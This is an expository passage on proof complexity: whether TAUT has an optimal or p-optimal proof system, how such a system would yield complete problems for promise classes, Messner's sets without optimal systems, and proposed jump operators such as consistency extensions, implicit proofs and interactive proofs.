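An optimal checker would let a program list the easy subsets of TAUT, and would make other lists possible as well. These lists would give complete problems to several complexity classes in which researchers have looked for them without success, which is one of the main arguments that no optimal checker exists. The same question can be asked about sets other than TAUT, and in 1999 Jochen Messner proved that some of them have no optimal proof system.

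### Promise classes

A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class has a polynomial-time translation into it. NP has a simple complete problem, which is to decide, given a nondeterministic machine M, an input x and a row of t zeros, whether M accepts x within t steps. Every NP problem is decided by some nondeterministic machine M that runs for at most q(|x|) steps on input x, where q is a polynomial, so the translation only has to copy x and add M and q(|x|) zeros.

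No program can decide whether an arbitrary machine runs in polynomial time, but the complete problem avoids having to decide this by stopping every machine after t steps.

Some classes impose a condition that nobody knows how to enforce in this way. UP contains the NP problems that have a machine with at most one accepting run on every input. For example, the problem of deciding whether a number x has a prime factor below k is in UP, because a machine can guess all the prime factors of x in increasing order, and only one guess is correct. The complete problem for NP does not carry over to UP, because the machine M in a given instance may have several accepting runs, and a time limit does not prevent this.

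A condition of this kind is a promise, and UP is a promise class. In *Do There Exist Complete Sets for Promise Classes?*, Beyersdorff and Sadowski describe such classes as lacking an easy syntactic machine model. In other words, no one knows a list of machines that all keep the promise and together accept every set in the class.

### Razborov's theorem on disjoint NP pairs

A disjoint NP pair consists of two NP sets A and B with no members in common. In public-key encryption, for example, A could contain the ciphertexts of messages that begin with 0, and B those of messages that begin with 1. Both sets are in NP because the message and the random choices used to encrypt it form a certificate. They are disjoint if every ciphertext has only one decryption. Anyone who can tell members of A from members of B in polynomial time can read the first bit of every message. According to *Survey of Disjoint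 NP-Pairs and Relations to Propositional Proof Systems* (Glaßer, Selman and Zhang, 2005), Selman, Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi noticed that secure public-key encryption requires a disjoint NP pair that no polynomial-time algorithm can separate.

Separating two sets can be much easier than recognizing either of them. For example, one set could contain the graphs that have k vertices all joined to one another, and the other the graphs whose vertices can be coloured with k − 1 colours so that neighbours differ. No graph is in both sets, and recognizing either set is NP-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm based on work by László Lovász separates them.

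A pair (A, B) reduces to a pair (C, D) if a polynomial-time program maps every member of A into C and every member of B into D, whatever it does with other strings. A disjoint NP pair is complete if every other disjoint NP pair reduces to it. The promise here is that the two machines defining a pair never accept the same input. Razborov (1994), in *On provably disjoint NP-pairs*, explains that no complete pair is known because it seems impossible to list the pairs of machines that satisfy this promise.

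An optimal checker P would remove the difficulty, because short P-proofs could certify that two machines keep the promise. For machines M and N, let D(M, N, n, t) be the propositional formula stating that M and N do not both accept the same n-bit string within t steps. It is built like τ_S(n) and is a tautology exactly when that statement is true.

Let U be the set of instances (M, N, x, 0^t, 0^s), where 0^t is a row of t zeros, for which M accepts x within t steps and D(M, N, |x|, t) has a P-proof of length at most s. V is defined in the same way, except that N rather than M must accept x within t steps.

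1. U and V are in NP. The certificate is an accepting run together with a P-proof, and the zeros make the instance long enough for both to have polynomial length.
2. U and V are disjoint. If an instance were in both, M and N would both accept x within t steps, although P proves that they do not. P is sound, so this cannot happen.
3. Every disjoint NP pair (A, B) reduces to (U, V). Let M and N accept A and B in time q(n). The formulas D(M, N, n, q(n)) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on are tautologies that a program can recognize in polynomial time. An optimal P therefore has proofs of them of length at most r(n), for some polynomial r. The reduction sends a string x of length n to (M, N, x, 0^q(n), 0^r(n)).

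P need not be p-optimal because the reduction only leaves room for a machine to guess a P-proof and does not have to find one itself.

A complete pair (U, V) also gives the seemingly impossible list of all disjoint NP pairs. For any two nondeterministic polynomial-time machines M and N and any polynomial-time program f, the list includes a pair of machines. The first accepts x if M accepts x and f(x) is in U, and the second accepts x if N accepts x and f(x) is in V. These two never accept the same string, because U and V are disjoint. Every disjoint NP pair (A, B) appears on the list, because some M accepts A, some N accepts B, and some f reduces (A, B) to (U, V). Glaßer and colleagues also state the converse, so a complete pair exists exactly when a program can list the disjoint NP pairs.

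Razborov worked with a more natural pair, now known as the canonical pair of P. Its first set contains the satisfiable formulas, each followed by any number of zeros. Its second set contains every formula F followed by s zeros for which "not F" has a P-proof of length at most s. If P is optimal, this pair is complete too. The reduction from (A, B) uses a program g that translates A into SAT, so g(x) is satisfiable exactly when x is in A. If x is in B, then "not g(x)" is a tautology, and some checker accepts any certificate that x is in B as a proof of that tautology. P simulates this checker, so for some polynomial r, "not g(x)" has a P-proof of length at most r(|x|). The reduction sends x to g(x) followed by r(|x|) zeros.

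If a proof system P were optimal, a polynomial-time algorithm that separated satisfiable formulas from those with short P-refutations could be used to separate every disjoint NP pair. Secure public-key encryption would then be impossible.

The main theorem of Razborov's 1994 paper is that, for several weak theories T of arithmetic, the canonical pair of a corresponding checker is complete among the pairs that T proves disjoint. For one of these theories, the checker is extended Frege. Later papers credit him with the theorem about optimal checkers, although Messner and Torán attributed it in 1997 to Russell Impagliazzo and Toniann Pitassi.

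As far as anyone knows, the existence of a complete pair would not imply that an optimal checker exists. Glaßer and colleagues report infinite sequences of checkers, each strictly stronger than the one before, whose canonical pairs all reduce to one another. A checker's canonical pair therefore loses much of the information about how strong the checker is.

### UP and sparse NP sets

For UP, the formula to prove is "M does not have two accepting runs of at most t steps on the same n-bit string". In Messner and Torán's complete problem, the answer for an instance (M, 0^t, w, x) is "yes" if w is a P-proof of this formula for n = |x| and M accepts x within t steps.

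The proof w must be part of the instance. If a machine guessed it instead, every further P-proof of the same formula would add an accepting run and break the promise. The program that translates a UP problem into the complete one must therefore produce w, and p-optimality guarantees that it can. If P is merely optimal, a short w still exists for each input length, but there may be no single translation program that can find them all. In that case, Messner and Torán get a complete problem only by allowing a separate translation circuit for each length, with w built in.

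For sparse NP sets, the formula expresses that M accepts at most b strings of length n within t steps. A counterexample consists of b + 1 strings with their accepting runs. An instance can give the number of M, the bound b, the time t and a maximum proof length s as rows of zeros, followed by x. An instance of length m has only about m^4 choices for the four rows, and each choice allows at most b strings x, so the set of "yes" instances is sparse. The machine should guess the proof, so an optimal checker is enough. Writing the proof into the instance could create a "yes" instance for every possible proof.

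Köbler and colleagues turned this method into a general theorem. A test set for a promise class lets one verify that a given machine keeps the promise on a given input. A promise class has a complete problem exactly when it has a test set with a p-optimal proof system. If the machines of the class can guess proofs without breaking the promise, an optimal proof system for the test set suffices.

### Promises that go beyond tautologies

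A problem is in NP ∩ coNP if it has two machines M and N such that exactly one of them accepts each input, M when the answer is "yes" and N when it is "no". A tautology can express that they never both accept, but the claim that at least one of them accepts x is a claim that a formula E(x) is satisfiable, since a satisfying assignment would encode an accepting run.

Suppose both TAUT and SAT have p-optimal proof systems. Then one complete problem is to decide, given M, N, x, a time limit and two proofs, whether both proofs are correct and M accepts x. One proof must show that the machines do not both accept, and the other that E(x) is satisfiable. If both are correct, exactly one machine accepts, and its accepting run certifies the answer. If either is wrong, the answer is "no", and checking the proofs shows this quickly. Satisfying assignments would not work as the SAT proofs, because the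 translating program would have to solve the original problem to write them. With a p-optimal system, the program could write a proof that E(x) is satisfiable without knowing which machine accepts.

In 1997, Sadowski showed that NP ∩ coNP has a complete problem if there is a p-optimal system for QBF, the set of true formulas in which "for all" and "there is" range over truth values. This is a stronger assumption, because both TAUT and SAT reduce to QBF. Köbler and Messner introduced test sets in *Complete Problems for Promise Classes by Optimal Proof Systems for Test Sets* and used them to improve earlier results like Sadowski's.

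TFNP contains search problems in which every input has a solution that a program can check in polynomial time, such as finding a prime factor of a whole number greater than 1. The guarantee that a solution exists means that certain formulas are satisfiable. A p-optimal proof system for SAT is therefore enough to give TFNP a complete problem. Each instance of that problem contains a proof that it has a solution, and if the proof is wrong, any answer counts as correct. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* credits the result jointly to Pudlák and to Beyersdorff, Köbler and Messner, in *Nondeterministic Functions and the Existence of Optimal Proof Systems*. Beyersdorff, Köbler and Messner also proved that satisfying assignments are a p-optimal system for SAT exactly when every optimal proof system is p-optimal.

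BPP contains the problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. To verify that an algorithm meets this bound, one has to estimate how many of its random choices lead to acceptance. Köbler, Messner and Torán show that BPP has a complete problem if there is a p-optimal proof system for a set that is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Claims at this level have two alternating quantifiers, as in "for every y there is a z". The same assumption gives complete problems for RP and ZPP, which restrict the errors of randomized algorithms further.

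| Class | Promise | Proof system that would give a complete problem |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint NP pairs | Two machines never accept the same input | Optimal for TAUT |
| Sparse NP sets | The machine accepts only polynomially many strings of each length | Optimal for TAUT |
| UP | The machine has at most one accepting run on each input | p-optimal for TAUT |
| NP ∩ coNP | Exactly one of two machines accepts each input | p-optimal for TAUT and another for SAT |
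| TFNP | Every input has a solution | p-optimal for SAT |
| BPP | The error probability is at most 1/3 on each input | p-optimal for a complete set of the second level |

A p-optimal system for QBF would give every complete problem in the table, because all the sets in the last column reduce to QBF.

### How much the missing complete problems count

If P = NP, all these classes have complete problems. Proving that one of them has none would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which no one has done. For now, the argument against optimal checkers rests on unsuccessful searches for complete problems and on intuitions about lists. Messner and Torán call their results "some evidence".

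Disjoint NP pairs provide the strongest argument against optimal checkers, since the argument requires only an optimal checker for TAUT. Glaßer and colleagues find it inconceivable that a program could list exactly the disjoint NP pairs, so they do not believe that optimal checkers exist. But intuitions about such lists can be wrong. No program can decide which programs run in polynomial time, yet adding time limits to programs gives a simple list that covers all of P. Nobody has found a comparable trick for disjoint pairs or shown that none exists.

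An optimal checker would also be enough to give the class of sparse NP sets a complete problem, and such a problem seems more plausible here. Juris Hartmanis and Yaacov Yesha found a sparse NP set that is complete if the translating program may query the set several times, and Uwe Schöning found sets that are complete under randomized translations.

We can conclude less about optimal checkers for TAUT from the other classes. If UP has no complete problem, TAUT has no p-optimal checker, but it could still have an optimal one. If TFNP has no complete problem, SAT has no p-optimal checker, but nothing follows about TAUT. If NP ∩ coNP has no complete problem, at least one of TAUT and SAT has no p-optimal checker, possibly only SAT. BPP offers hardly any evidence, because most complexity theorists expect BPP = P, in which case BPP has complete problems.

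### Proof systems for sets other than TAUT

The Cook–Reckhow definition applies to any set L if one replaces TAUT with L. Every nonempty NP set, like SAT, has an optimal proof system because certificates of membership are short proofs. Every nonempty set in P has a p-optimal system, in which each element is its own proof.

Messner used a diagonal argument to construct a set with no optimal proof system, and Egidy (2026) gives a modern proof. Let N_1, N_2 and so on be the nondeterministic machines. Let 0^i 1 0^j be the string of i zeros, a one and j more zeros, and let n be its length. The set L contains this string exactly when N_i does not accept it within 2^n steps. An accepting run of at most 2^n steps certifies that the string is not in L, so L is in coNE.

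Let P be any proof system for L.

1. Consider the machine that, on input x, guesses a string w and accepts if w is a P-proof of x. It accepts exactly the members of L. Let i be its number.
2. For this i, every string 0^i 1 0^j is in L. If one of them were not, N_i would accept it, by the definition of L. But N_i accepts only members of L.
3. Since these strings are in L, N_i accepts them, but it needs more than 2^n steps. Their P-proofs must therefore be long, because N_i could guess and check a short proof quickly. If checking a proof of length m takes about m² steps, the proofs have length at least about 2^(n/2).
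4. Let Q be the system that accepts all P-proofs and also accepts a special marker followed by 0^i 1 0^j as a proof of 0^i 1 0^j. By step 2, Q proves only members of L. Its proofs of these strings have n + 1 symbols, so P does not simulate Q.

P was arbitrary, so L has no optimal proof system. The argument resembles Pudlák's finite version of Gödel's theorem, which uses a formula equivalent to the statement that it has no short proof. Here, a string 0^i 1 0^j is in L exactly when P has no short proof that it is.

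The argument also works with 2^n replaced by any time bound that grows faster than every polynomial and that a machine can compute within that bound. An example is n^(log\* n), which is at most n^5 for every n up to 2^65,536. Some sets just above coNP in complexity therefore have no optimal proof system.

### Closure under reductions

Köbler and Messner proved in 1998 that if a nonempty set B reduces to a set A, and A has an optimal proof system P, then B has one too. The reduction is a function f such that x is in B exactly when f(x) is in A. A proof of x in the new system for B consists of x and a P-proof of f(x).

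To see that the new system is optimal, let Q be any proof system for B. We can extend P to another proof system for A by also accepting each Q-proof of a string x as a proof of f(x), with a marker to tell the two kinds of proof apart. P is optimal, so it simulates this extension, and f(x) has a P-proof at most polynomially longer than the Q-proof of x. Adding x to that P-proof gives a proof of x in the new system. If P is p-optimal, a program can carry out this translation in polynomial time, so the new system is p-optimal too.

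A set is coNE-hard if every set in coNE, including Messner's set L, reduces to it. If a coNE-hard set had an optimal proof system, L would have one too, so no coNE-hard set has one. One such set is the set of true sentences of Presburger arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication that logicians have studied since the 1920s. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed how to encode even doubly exponentially long computations in short sentences of this theory, which makes its set of true sentences coNE-hard. Therefore, for any checker of these sentences, there is another with far shorter proofs of some of them.

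Messner also proved that sets hard for E have no p-optimal system. Both results concern proof systems without advice.

### Why the argument does not reach TAUT

TAUT is not coNE-hard. If it were, every problem in coNE would be in coNP, which would contradict the theorem that nondeterministic machines can solve more problems in exponential time than in polynomial time.

One could instead try to put Messner's set inside coNP by replacing 2^n with a polynomial bound such as n^k. The resulting set reduces to TAUT, so if it had no optimal system, neither would TAUT. The first two steps of the argument still work, but the third shows only that guessing and checking a P-proof takes more than n^k steps. Increasing k raises this lower bound but also changes the set, and the bound for each set is still polynomial. Simulation permits any polynomial increase in length, so there is no contradiction. A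 bound that exceeds every polynomial would give a contradiction, but the set would no longer be guaranteed to be in coNP.

A proof that TAUT has no optimal proof system would have to establish much more than the proof for Messner's set. Every set in NP has an optimal system, so a set without one lies outside NP. Diagonalization is enough to show this for Messner's set, but showing that TAUT lies outside NP would prove NP ≠ coNP.

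No one knows of any set outside NP that has an optimal proof system, or of any set outside P that has a p-optimal one. In *Upward Translation of Optimal and P-Optimal Proof Systems in the Boolean Hierarchy*, Egidy, Glaßer and Herold (2023) describe a search for the tipping point at which complexity classes begin to contain sets without such systems. For optimal systems, it lies between NP, where every set has one, and coNE, where some sets do not. For p-optimal systems, it lies between P and E. They show that if TAUT and SAT both have p-optimal systems, then so does every nonempty set built from finitely many NP sets by unions, intersections and complements.

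Under further assumptions, some sets outside NP do have optimal systems. Messner showed that if NP = coNP, such sets exist with arbitrarily high complexity. Chen, Flum and Müller found some in NE under the Measure Hypothesis, which is roughly the assumption that NP makes up a non-negligible part of E. In *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find*, Egidy and Glaßer (2024) consider it unclear whether to expect optimal systems for sets outside NP in general, because no widely believed assumption about complexity classes is known to settle the question.

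## 1989–2024: The conjecture that no best checker exists, and the search for a rule that improves any checker

Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured in 1989 that TAUT has no optimal checker, and this remains the usual conjecture. One way to prove it would be to find a rule that turns every checker into another that the original cannot simulate. Logicians have proposed several rules, but no one has proved that any of them works.

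### Reasons for and against the conjecture

Pudlák gives one argument for the conjecture that starts from Gödel's theorem. There is no strongest true theory, because adding Con(T) to a true theory T always makes it stronger. Every checker is at most as strong as the checker P(T) of some theory T. If stronger theories keep giving shorter proofs of tautologies, no checker can be the best. But a stronger theory need not give shorter proofs of tautologies, since the huge gap in proof length between Gödel–Bernays and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory disappears when one writes the sentences as propositional formulas.

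Pudlák also argues from experience that checkers usually become stronger when the lines of their proofs may contain more expressive formulas. This is a theorem for constant-depth Frege systems. Allowing quantifiers over truth values seems to make checkers stronger still, and there is no obvious limit to how expressive formulas can be. An optimal checker would also give complete problems to several promise classes, which counts against its existence. Since 1989, no one has proposed a particular checker with a convincing reason to think it optimal.

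However, the theorems behind this experience concern only weak systems. As of December 2026, no one could rule out that even an ordinary Frege system is the best checker. The conjecture also implies NE ≠ coNE, so someone who is sure only that NP ≠ coNP can still doubt it.

Pudlák admits that belief in such conjectures rests on subjective feelings, since mathematics has no experiments that could support them. He suggests that researchers can also treat them as axioms, as they already do with P ≠ NP, and study what follows. Cryptographers have since constructed a form of zero-knowledge proof that needs no interaction using two assumptions, one of which is that no optimal proof system exists.

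The analogy with Gödel's theorem is exact for p-optimal checkers. Pudlák shows that a p-optimal checker exists if and only if some theory T can prove every checker sound, using the most convenient program for each one. Given such a T, P(T) is p-optimal by the soundness lemma. Conversely, suppose P is p-optimal, and let T be S^1_2 with the axiom that P is sound. For any checker Q, some program f translates Q-proofs into P-proofs. One can rewrite Q to accept w as a proof of A only if P also accepts f(w) as a proof of A. The new program accepts the same proofs as Q, and T can prove it sound because every formula it proves is also proved by P.

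### Pudlák's two branches

In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák made the conjecture part of a larger programme. Its guiding idea is that a weak theory may be unable to prove a true sentence because a computational problem associated with the sentence is too hard. One branch of the programme's conjectures concerns sentences stating that no string is a counterexample, such as "checker Q makes no errors" or "these two NP sets have no common member". The other concerns sentences stating that every input has a solution, which correspond to the search problems in TFNP.

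Pudlák's main conjecture in the TFNP branch is that for every theory T, some TFNP problem does not reduce to any problem that T proves always has a solution. This is equivalent to the claim that TFNP has no complete problem. If TFNP had a complete problem, we could add to S^1_2 the axiom that this problem always has a solution, and the conjecture would fail for the resulting theory because every TFNP problem reduces to the complete one. Conversely, for each theory T, all the TFNP problems that T proves always have a solution reduce to a single TFNP problem, because each instance of it can include a T-proof that a solution exists. If the conjecture failed for T, this single problem would be complete.

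One TFNP problem is based on the pigeonhole principle. A fast program maps the numbers from 0 to N to numbers below N, and the task is to find two numbers that it maps to the same value. If N has 100 digits, no one can list all the values, and researchers know of no fast method. Every TFNP problem depends on some mathematical principle that guarantees a solution, and Pudlák thinks it unlikely that one principle covers them all.

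TFNP problems are also connected to consistency. Jacques Herbrand proved that a sentence of the form "for all x, F(x)", with no quantifiers in F, is consistent exactly when every finite set of its instances is satisfiable as a propositional formula. Each consistent sentence of this form therefore defines a search problem, which is to find truth values that make a given finite set of its instances all true. Pudlák proved that every TFNP problem reduces to such a problem for some consistent sentence.

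A weaker conjecture about reflection connects the two branches. For a theory T, the finite reflection statement for n is roughly that if T has a proof of at most n symbols that a certain string has a short certificate, then the string does have one. If the supposed certificate is for an absurd claim such as "0 = 1", this reduces to Con_T(n). Pudlák conjectures that for every theory S there is a consistent T for which no program can write S-proofs of these statements in time polynomial in n.

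| If there is no … | then there is no … |
|---|---|
| complete disjoint NP pair | optimal checker for TAUT |
| complete problem for UP | p-optimal checker for TAUT |
| complete disjoint coNP pair | complete problem for TFNP |
| complete problem for TFNP | p-optimal proof system for SAT |
| complete problem for NP ∩ coNP | theory with fast reflection proofs |
| p-optimal checker for TAUT | theory with fast reflection proofs |
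| p-optimal proof system for SAT | theory with fast reflection proofs |

Even the weakest of these conjectures, that no theory has fast reflection proofs, implies P ≠ NP. No one knows whether the absence of a p-optimal checker for TAUT implies that TFNP has no complete problem, or whether the converse holds. Pudlák is less sure of some of the stronger conjectures. He reports little evidence for the conjecture about disjoint NP pairs, and he only leans towards thinking that no complete disjoint coNP pair exists.

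### Jump operators

A jump operator for TAUT is a rule J that assigns to each checker P a checker J(P) that P does not simulate. If no optimal checker exists, we can define J by choosing, for each P, a checker that P does not simulate. If an optimal checker exists, it simulates every checker, so there is no jump operator. The conjecture is therefore equivalent to the existence of a jump operator, but the choices that define J may be impossible to compute. A jump operator is recursive if a program can compute the code of J(P) from the code of P.

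Messner's set L, which has no optimal proof system, has a recursive jump operator. Given the code of any proof system P for L, a program can write down a system that, by Messner's argument, P does not simulate. Egidy used this to show that the sets covered by Messner's theorem have recursive jump operators. Egidy also proved that if a set has a recursive jump operator, so does every set it reduces to. Essentially all the sets now known to have no optimal proof system therefore have a recursive jump operator.

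No one has found a recursive jump operator for TAUT. Khaniki asked in *Jump operators, Interactive Proofs and Proof Complexity Generators* (2024) whether one must exist if there is no optimal checker. Egidy showed in 2026 that no relativizing proof can establish that it must.

A recursive jump operator exists if and only if a polynomial-time one does, which is one of several equivalences that Khaniki proved. Suppose some program computes a jump operator J, however slowly. Define J′(P) as the checker that computes the code of J(P) and then runs J(P) on the given proof. For any fixed P, computing that code takes a constant number of steps, so J′(P) still runs in polynomial time. Writing down J′(P) only requires combining the code for J with the code of P, which takes very little time, so J′ is a polynomial-time operator.

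### Adding the consistency of T

The oldest explicit candidate replaces P(T) with P(T + Con(T)). In *A hierarchy of propositional proof systems* (2022), Pudlák says that he and Jan Mycielski conjectured in 1984 that this always gives a stronger checker. Egidy adds that a candidate jump operator is implicit in Buss's work of 1985. The consistency jump applies to an arbitrary checker P by taking T to be the theory S(P), which contains the axiom that P is sound, and replacing P with P(T + Con(T)). If P(T) cannot simulate the new checker, neither can P, because P(T) p-simulates P.

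The formulas that should be hard for P(T) are the propositional translations of Con_T′(n), where T′ is T + Con(T) and Con_T′(n) states that no proof in T′ of length at most n reaches a contradiction. The translations of Con_T(n) would not work, because P(T) already has short proofs of them when T has finitely many axioms. When T has infinitely many axioms, these short proofs may not exist. Pudlák shows that if no optimal checker exists, every theory has an extension without polynomially long proofs of its own finite consistency.

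The formulas for Con_T′(n) determine whether the jump succeeds:

- P(T′) has short proofs of them, by Pudlák's theorem of 1986. If P(T) does not, then P(T) does not simulate P(T′).
- If P(T) does have short proofs of them, it simulates P(T′), by the argument that Krajíček and Pudlák used in 1989 to get an optimal checker from a theory with short consistency proofs.

Proving that the jump succeeds for even one theory T containing S^1_2 would therefore require a superpolynomial lower bound on P(T)-proofs. Because P(T) simulates extended Frege, the same formulas would also be hard for extended Frege and for Frege, which would give the first superpolynomial lower bound for Frege systems. A proof for every T would also show that no optimal checker exists, and hence that NP ≠ coNP.

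Pudlák supports the choice of Con(T) with an argument that adds consistency statements repeatedly. Let T_0 be T and let T_(k+1) be T_k + Con(T_k). Suppose every theory had polynomially long proofs of the finite consistency of the next theory in such a sequence. Then T_0 would also have them for T_2. If T_2 had a contradiction of length n, T_1 could verify it, but T_1 would also have a short proof that no such contradiction exists. T_1 would then contain a contradiction of polynomial length, which T_0 can rule out.

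The same reasoning applies to T_3 and beyond, and the polynomials compound. If each step squares the length, T_0 proves the finite consistency of T_3 in length n^8 and that of T_10 in length n^1,024. These bounds are still polynomial, so if adding consistency never helped, the checkers of all the theories T_k would be equivalent to P(T_0). That seems unlikely, but the argument does not rule out that adding consistency gains nothing for some particular T.

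Other axioms can be very hard to prove and still not improve the checker. Let S be a consistent theory with finitely many axioms that can encode sequences, and let R be any consistent theory that extends S, however strong. Hrubeš constructed a true sentence F that R cannot prove, yet P(S) simulates P(S + F). By self-reference, S proves that F is equivalent to this statement:

for every R-proof x of F, there is an S-proof of "not F" with at most 2^|x| symbols.

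1. R does not prove F, so no string is an R-proof of F. For any n, S can check this one by one for all strings x with 2^|x| < n. There are fewer than 2n of them, so the proof has polynomial length.
2. Suppose S had a proof of "not F" with at most n symbols. Any R-proof x of F would have 2^|x| ≥ n, so the proof of "not F" would be short enough for the statement above. F would then be true. S can follow this reasoning, so S would also prove F.
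3. S would therefore have a contradiction of length polynomial in n. S has short proofs that it has no such contradiction.

Together these steps give a polynomially long S-proof that S cannot refute F in n symbols, which amounts to Con_(S+F)(n). So the fact that a strong theory cannot prove an axiom does not by itself show whether the axiom will improve a checker.

### Implicit proofs

In 2004 Krajíček proposed a jump that applies to checkers directly. It uses the fact that a circuit with 100 inputs can describe a string of 2^100 bits, about 1.3 × 10^30, by outputting the bit at any given position. For a checker P, the implicit system iP accepts a pair (C, D) as a proof of A. The circuit C describes a P-proof of A that may be exponentially long, and D is an ordinary P-proof that C describes a correct one. If P is sound, then D ensures that the long proof is a P-proof of A, so iP is sound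 too.

Short descriptions of long proofs are easy to find. For example, a small circuit can describe the truth table of any formula A by evaluating A on any given row. Finding D is harder, because D must show that the truth table proves A. This requires showing that A is true in every row, which is no easier than proving A. An implicit proof can help only if P can verify the long proof more easily than it can prove A itself.

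Pudlák states the conjecture that P never p-simulates iP, and no one has proved it. He also hopes to show that infinitely many successive implicit jumps have the same effect as adding consistency once. To make this precise, he has to define the limit of a sequence of checkers P_1, P_2 and so on. The limit of a sequence of theories is the theory with all their axioms. For checkers, he requires a single program that translates proofs from any P_i into the limit system, and another that converts each proof in the limit system into a P_i-proof of the same formula for some i.

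### Khaniki's operator and interactive proofs

Khaniki's candidate of 2024 uses interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing time asks random questions of a prover with unlimited computing power. The best-known example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024) uses the protocol to verify that a set of clauses with n variables is unsatisfiable.

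1. The verifier turns the clauses into a polynomial that has the value 1 at satisfying assignments and 0 at all other assignments. The sum of its values over all 2^n assignments is the number of satisfying assignments, which the prover claims is 0. All calculations are modulo a prime larger than 2^n.
2. The prover sends a polynomial g(X) in one variable. It should be the sum over all assignments to the other variables, with X in place of the first variable. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0.
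3. The verifier chooses a random number r and puts it in place of the first variable. The prover must now show that the remaining sum is g(r), so they repeat the previous step with the second variable.
4. After n rounds, every variable has a value. The verifier evaluates the original polynomial at these values and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

If the clauses are satisfiable, the prover must send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a random r almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. In the pigeonhole clauses for ten holes, each of the 110 variables occurs in 11 clauses. For satisfiable clauses with the same counts, the prover could deceive the verifier with probability at most 1,210/2^110, which is less than 10^−30.

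An honest prover has to compute sums with exponentially many terms. But if a small circuit can compute the prover's answers, the circuit can serve as the proof, and the verifier can run both sides of the conversation alone. A written proof checked by a randomized verifier is called a Merlin–Arthur proof. As in Krajíček's implicit proofs, a small circuit replaces an exponentially large amount of evidence, but here the verifier tests the evidence at random points. A Merlin–Arthur system is not a checker in Cook and Reckhow's sense, because it may accept a false formula with small probability.

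Khaniki also proved the protocol sound in a fairly weak theory, S^1_2 extended by a limited use of exponentiation. It is not known whether the operator always produces a system that the original checker cannot simulate.

### Generators of hard tautologies

To show that a checker P is not optimal, it is enough to find a sequence of tautologies that a program can write down but that have no polynomially long P-proofs. A hard tautology generator takes the code of any checker P and produces such a sequence. Khaniki proved that a recursive generator exists exactly when TAUT has a recursive jump operator. As with jump operators, a polynomial-time generator exists whenever a recursive one does.

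One direction is simple. Given the generator, let J(P) accept all P-proofs and also accept a marker followed by n ones as a proof of the nth hard tautology for P. Then P does not simulate J(P).

Conversely, suppose J is a recursive jump operator. Let P\* be extended Frege with axioms expressing that P is sound for proofs up to each length. P\* p-simulates P but does not simulate J(P\*). So the formulas expressing that J(P\*) is sound for proofs of length at most n have no polynomially long P\*-proofs, and therefore no polynomially long P-proofs. A program can compute these formulas from the code of P.

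Krajíček and Alexander Razborov have studied another source of hard formulas, called proof complexity generators. Let g be a fast function that turns n bits into n + 1 bits. It has at most 2^n outputs, so at least half of the 2^(n+1) strings of length n + 1 are not outputs. For each such string b, the statement "no input gives b" is a tautology. Ren, Wang and Zhong (2025), in *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits*, call g a generator for a proof system if it is infeasible to prove any of these tautologies in that system.

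Krajíček conjectured that a single function g is hard for every checker. This means that for each checker and each polynomial bound, only finitely many of the tautologies stating that a string b is not an output of g have proofs within the bound. A function g is hard in this sense exactly when every infinite NP set contains an output of g. If some infinite NP set contained none, a checker could accept certificates of membership in that set as short proofs that its members are not outputs. Conversely, if a checker had short proofs that infinitely many strings are not outputs, those strings would form an infinite NP set containing no outputs.

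Krajíček's conjecture would imply NP ≠ coNP but apparently not that no optimal checker exists, since a function g that is hard for an optimal checker is hard for all the others too. Pudlák lists the connection between this conjecture and his own as an open problem. The function g also does not directly provide a jump operator. To add one of the hard tautologies to a checker, a program must first find a string b that g never outputs, a task known as the range avoidance problem. A random b works at least half the time, but a checker that accepts the formula for a b that g does output is unsound.

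Ren and colleagues constructed such generators from demi-bits generators, a kind of pseudorandom generator from cryptography. A small test that is allowed to guess cannot certify a large share of strings as non-outputs of a demi-bits generator, but it may certify a few. A proof complexity generator must allow no such exceptions, or at most finitely many. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) reports evidence that no generator computed by a single program can be secure against all proof systems at once, which counts against Krajíček's conjecture. Generators for particular proof systems could still exist.

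### Monroe's criterion

Some new axioms improve a theory's checker and others do not. In *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories*, Monroe (2025) proposed a criterion for predicting which ones do, based on interpretations. An interpretation of S + F in S is a translation of formulas that preserves "and", "not" and "if … then" and turns every theorem of S + F into a theorem of S. Geometers used this kind of translation to show that non-Euclidean geometry is consistent if Euclidean geometry is, translating "line" as a certain kind of arc inside a disc.

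Emil Jeřábek showed that, under suitable conditions, S simulates S + F if S can interpret S + F. Monroe argues that S also p-simulates S + F if a program can compute the interpretation in polynomial time. He first rewrites each proof in S + F so that every line is a theorem. Before each line, he inserts an implication from all the earlier lines to that line. This increases the proof's length only polynomially. In a proof of 100 lines, for example, the implications repeat earlier lines 4,950 times in total. Translating every line then gives a proof in S.

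The final line of this proof is the translation of "A is a tautology", which may be a different sentence from the original. Monroe acknowledges this and suggests treating the translation as another way to express the tautology. If S has short proofs of its own finite consistency, one can also repair the argument using the 1989 method. If A were false, S + F would refute "A is a tautology", and translating this refutation would give a contradiction in S, which S can rule out.

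Monroe also gives a converse, but only for simulations that S can prove. His theorem is that S proves "S efficiently interprets S + F" exactly when S proves "S p-simulates S + F". The argument from p-simulation to interpretation contains a doubtful step, from "for each b, S proves that all numbers up to b have a certain property" to "S proves that all numbers have it". This inference is not valid in general, since Peano arithmetic proves each of its own finite consistency statements but not its full consistency.

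Even if the theorem is correct, it does not decide whether a p-optimal checker exists, as Monroe states when withdrawing an earlier claim. S might p-simulate S + F without being able to prove that it does.

Monroe's further conjectures are much stronger than the nonexistence of an optimal checker. According to one, whenever S does not simulate S + F, proving Con_(S+F)(n) in S takes about 2^(n(1−ε)) symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Proof lengths would then be either polynomial or close to that of exhaustive search. Monroe notes that the conjecture cannot hold for every n, because one can add the statement for n = 1,000 to S as an axiom.

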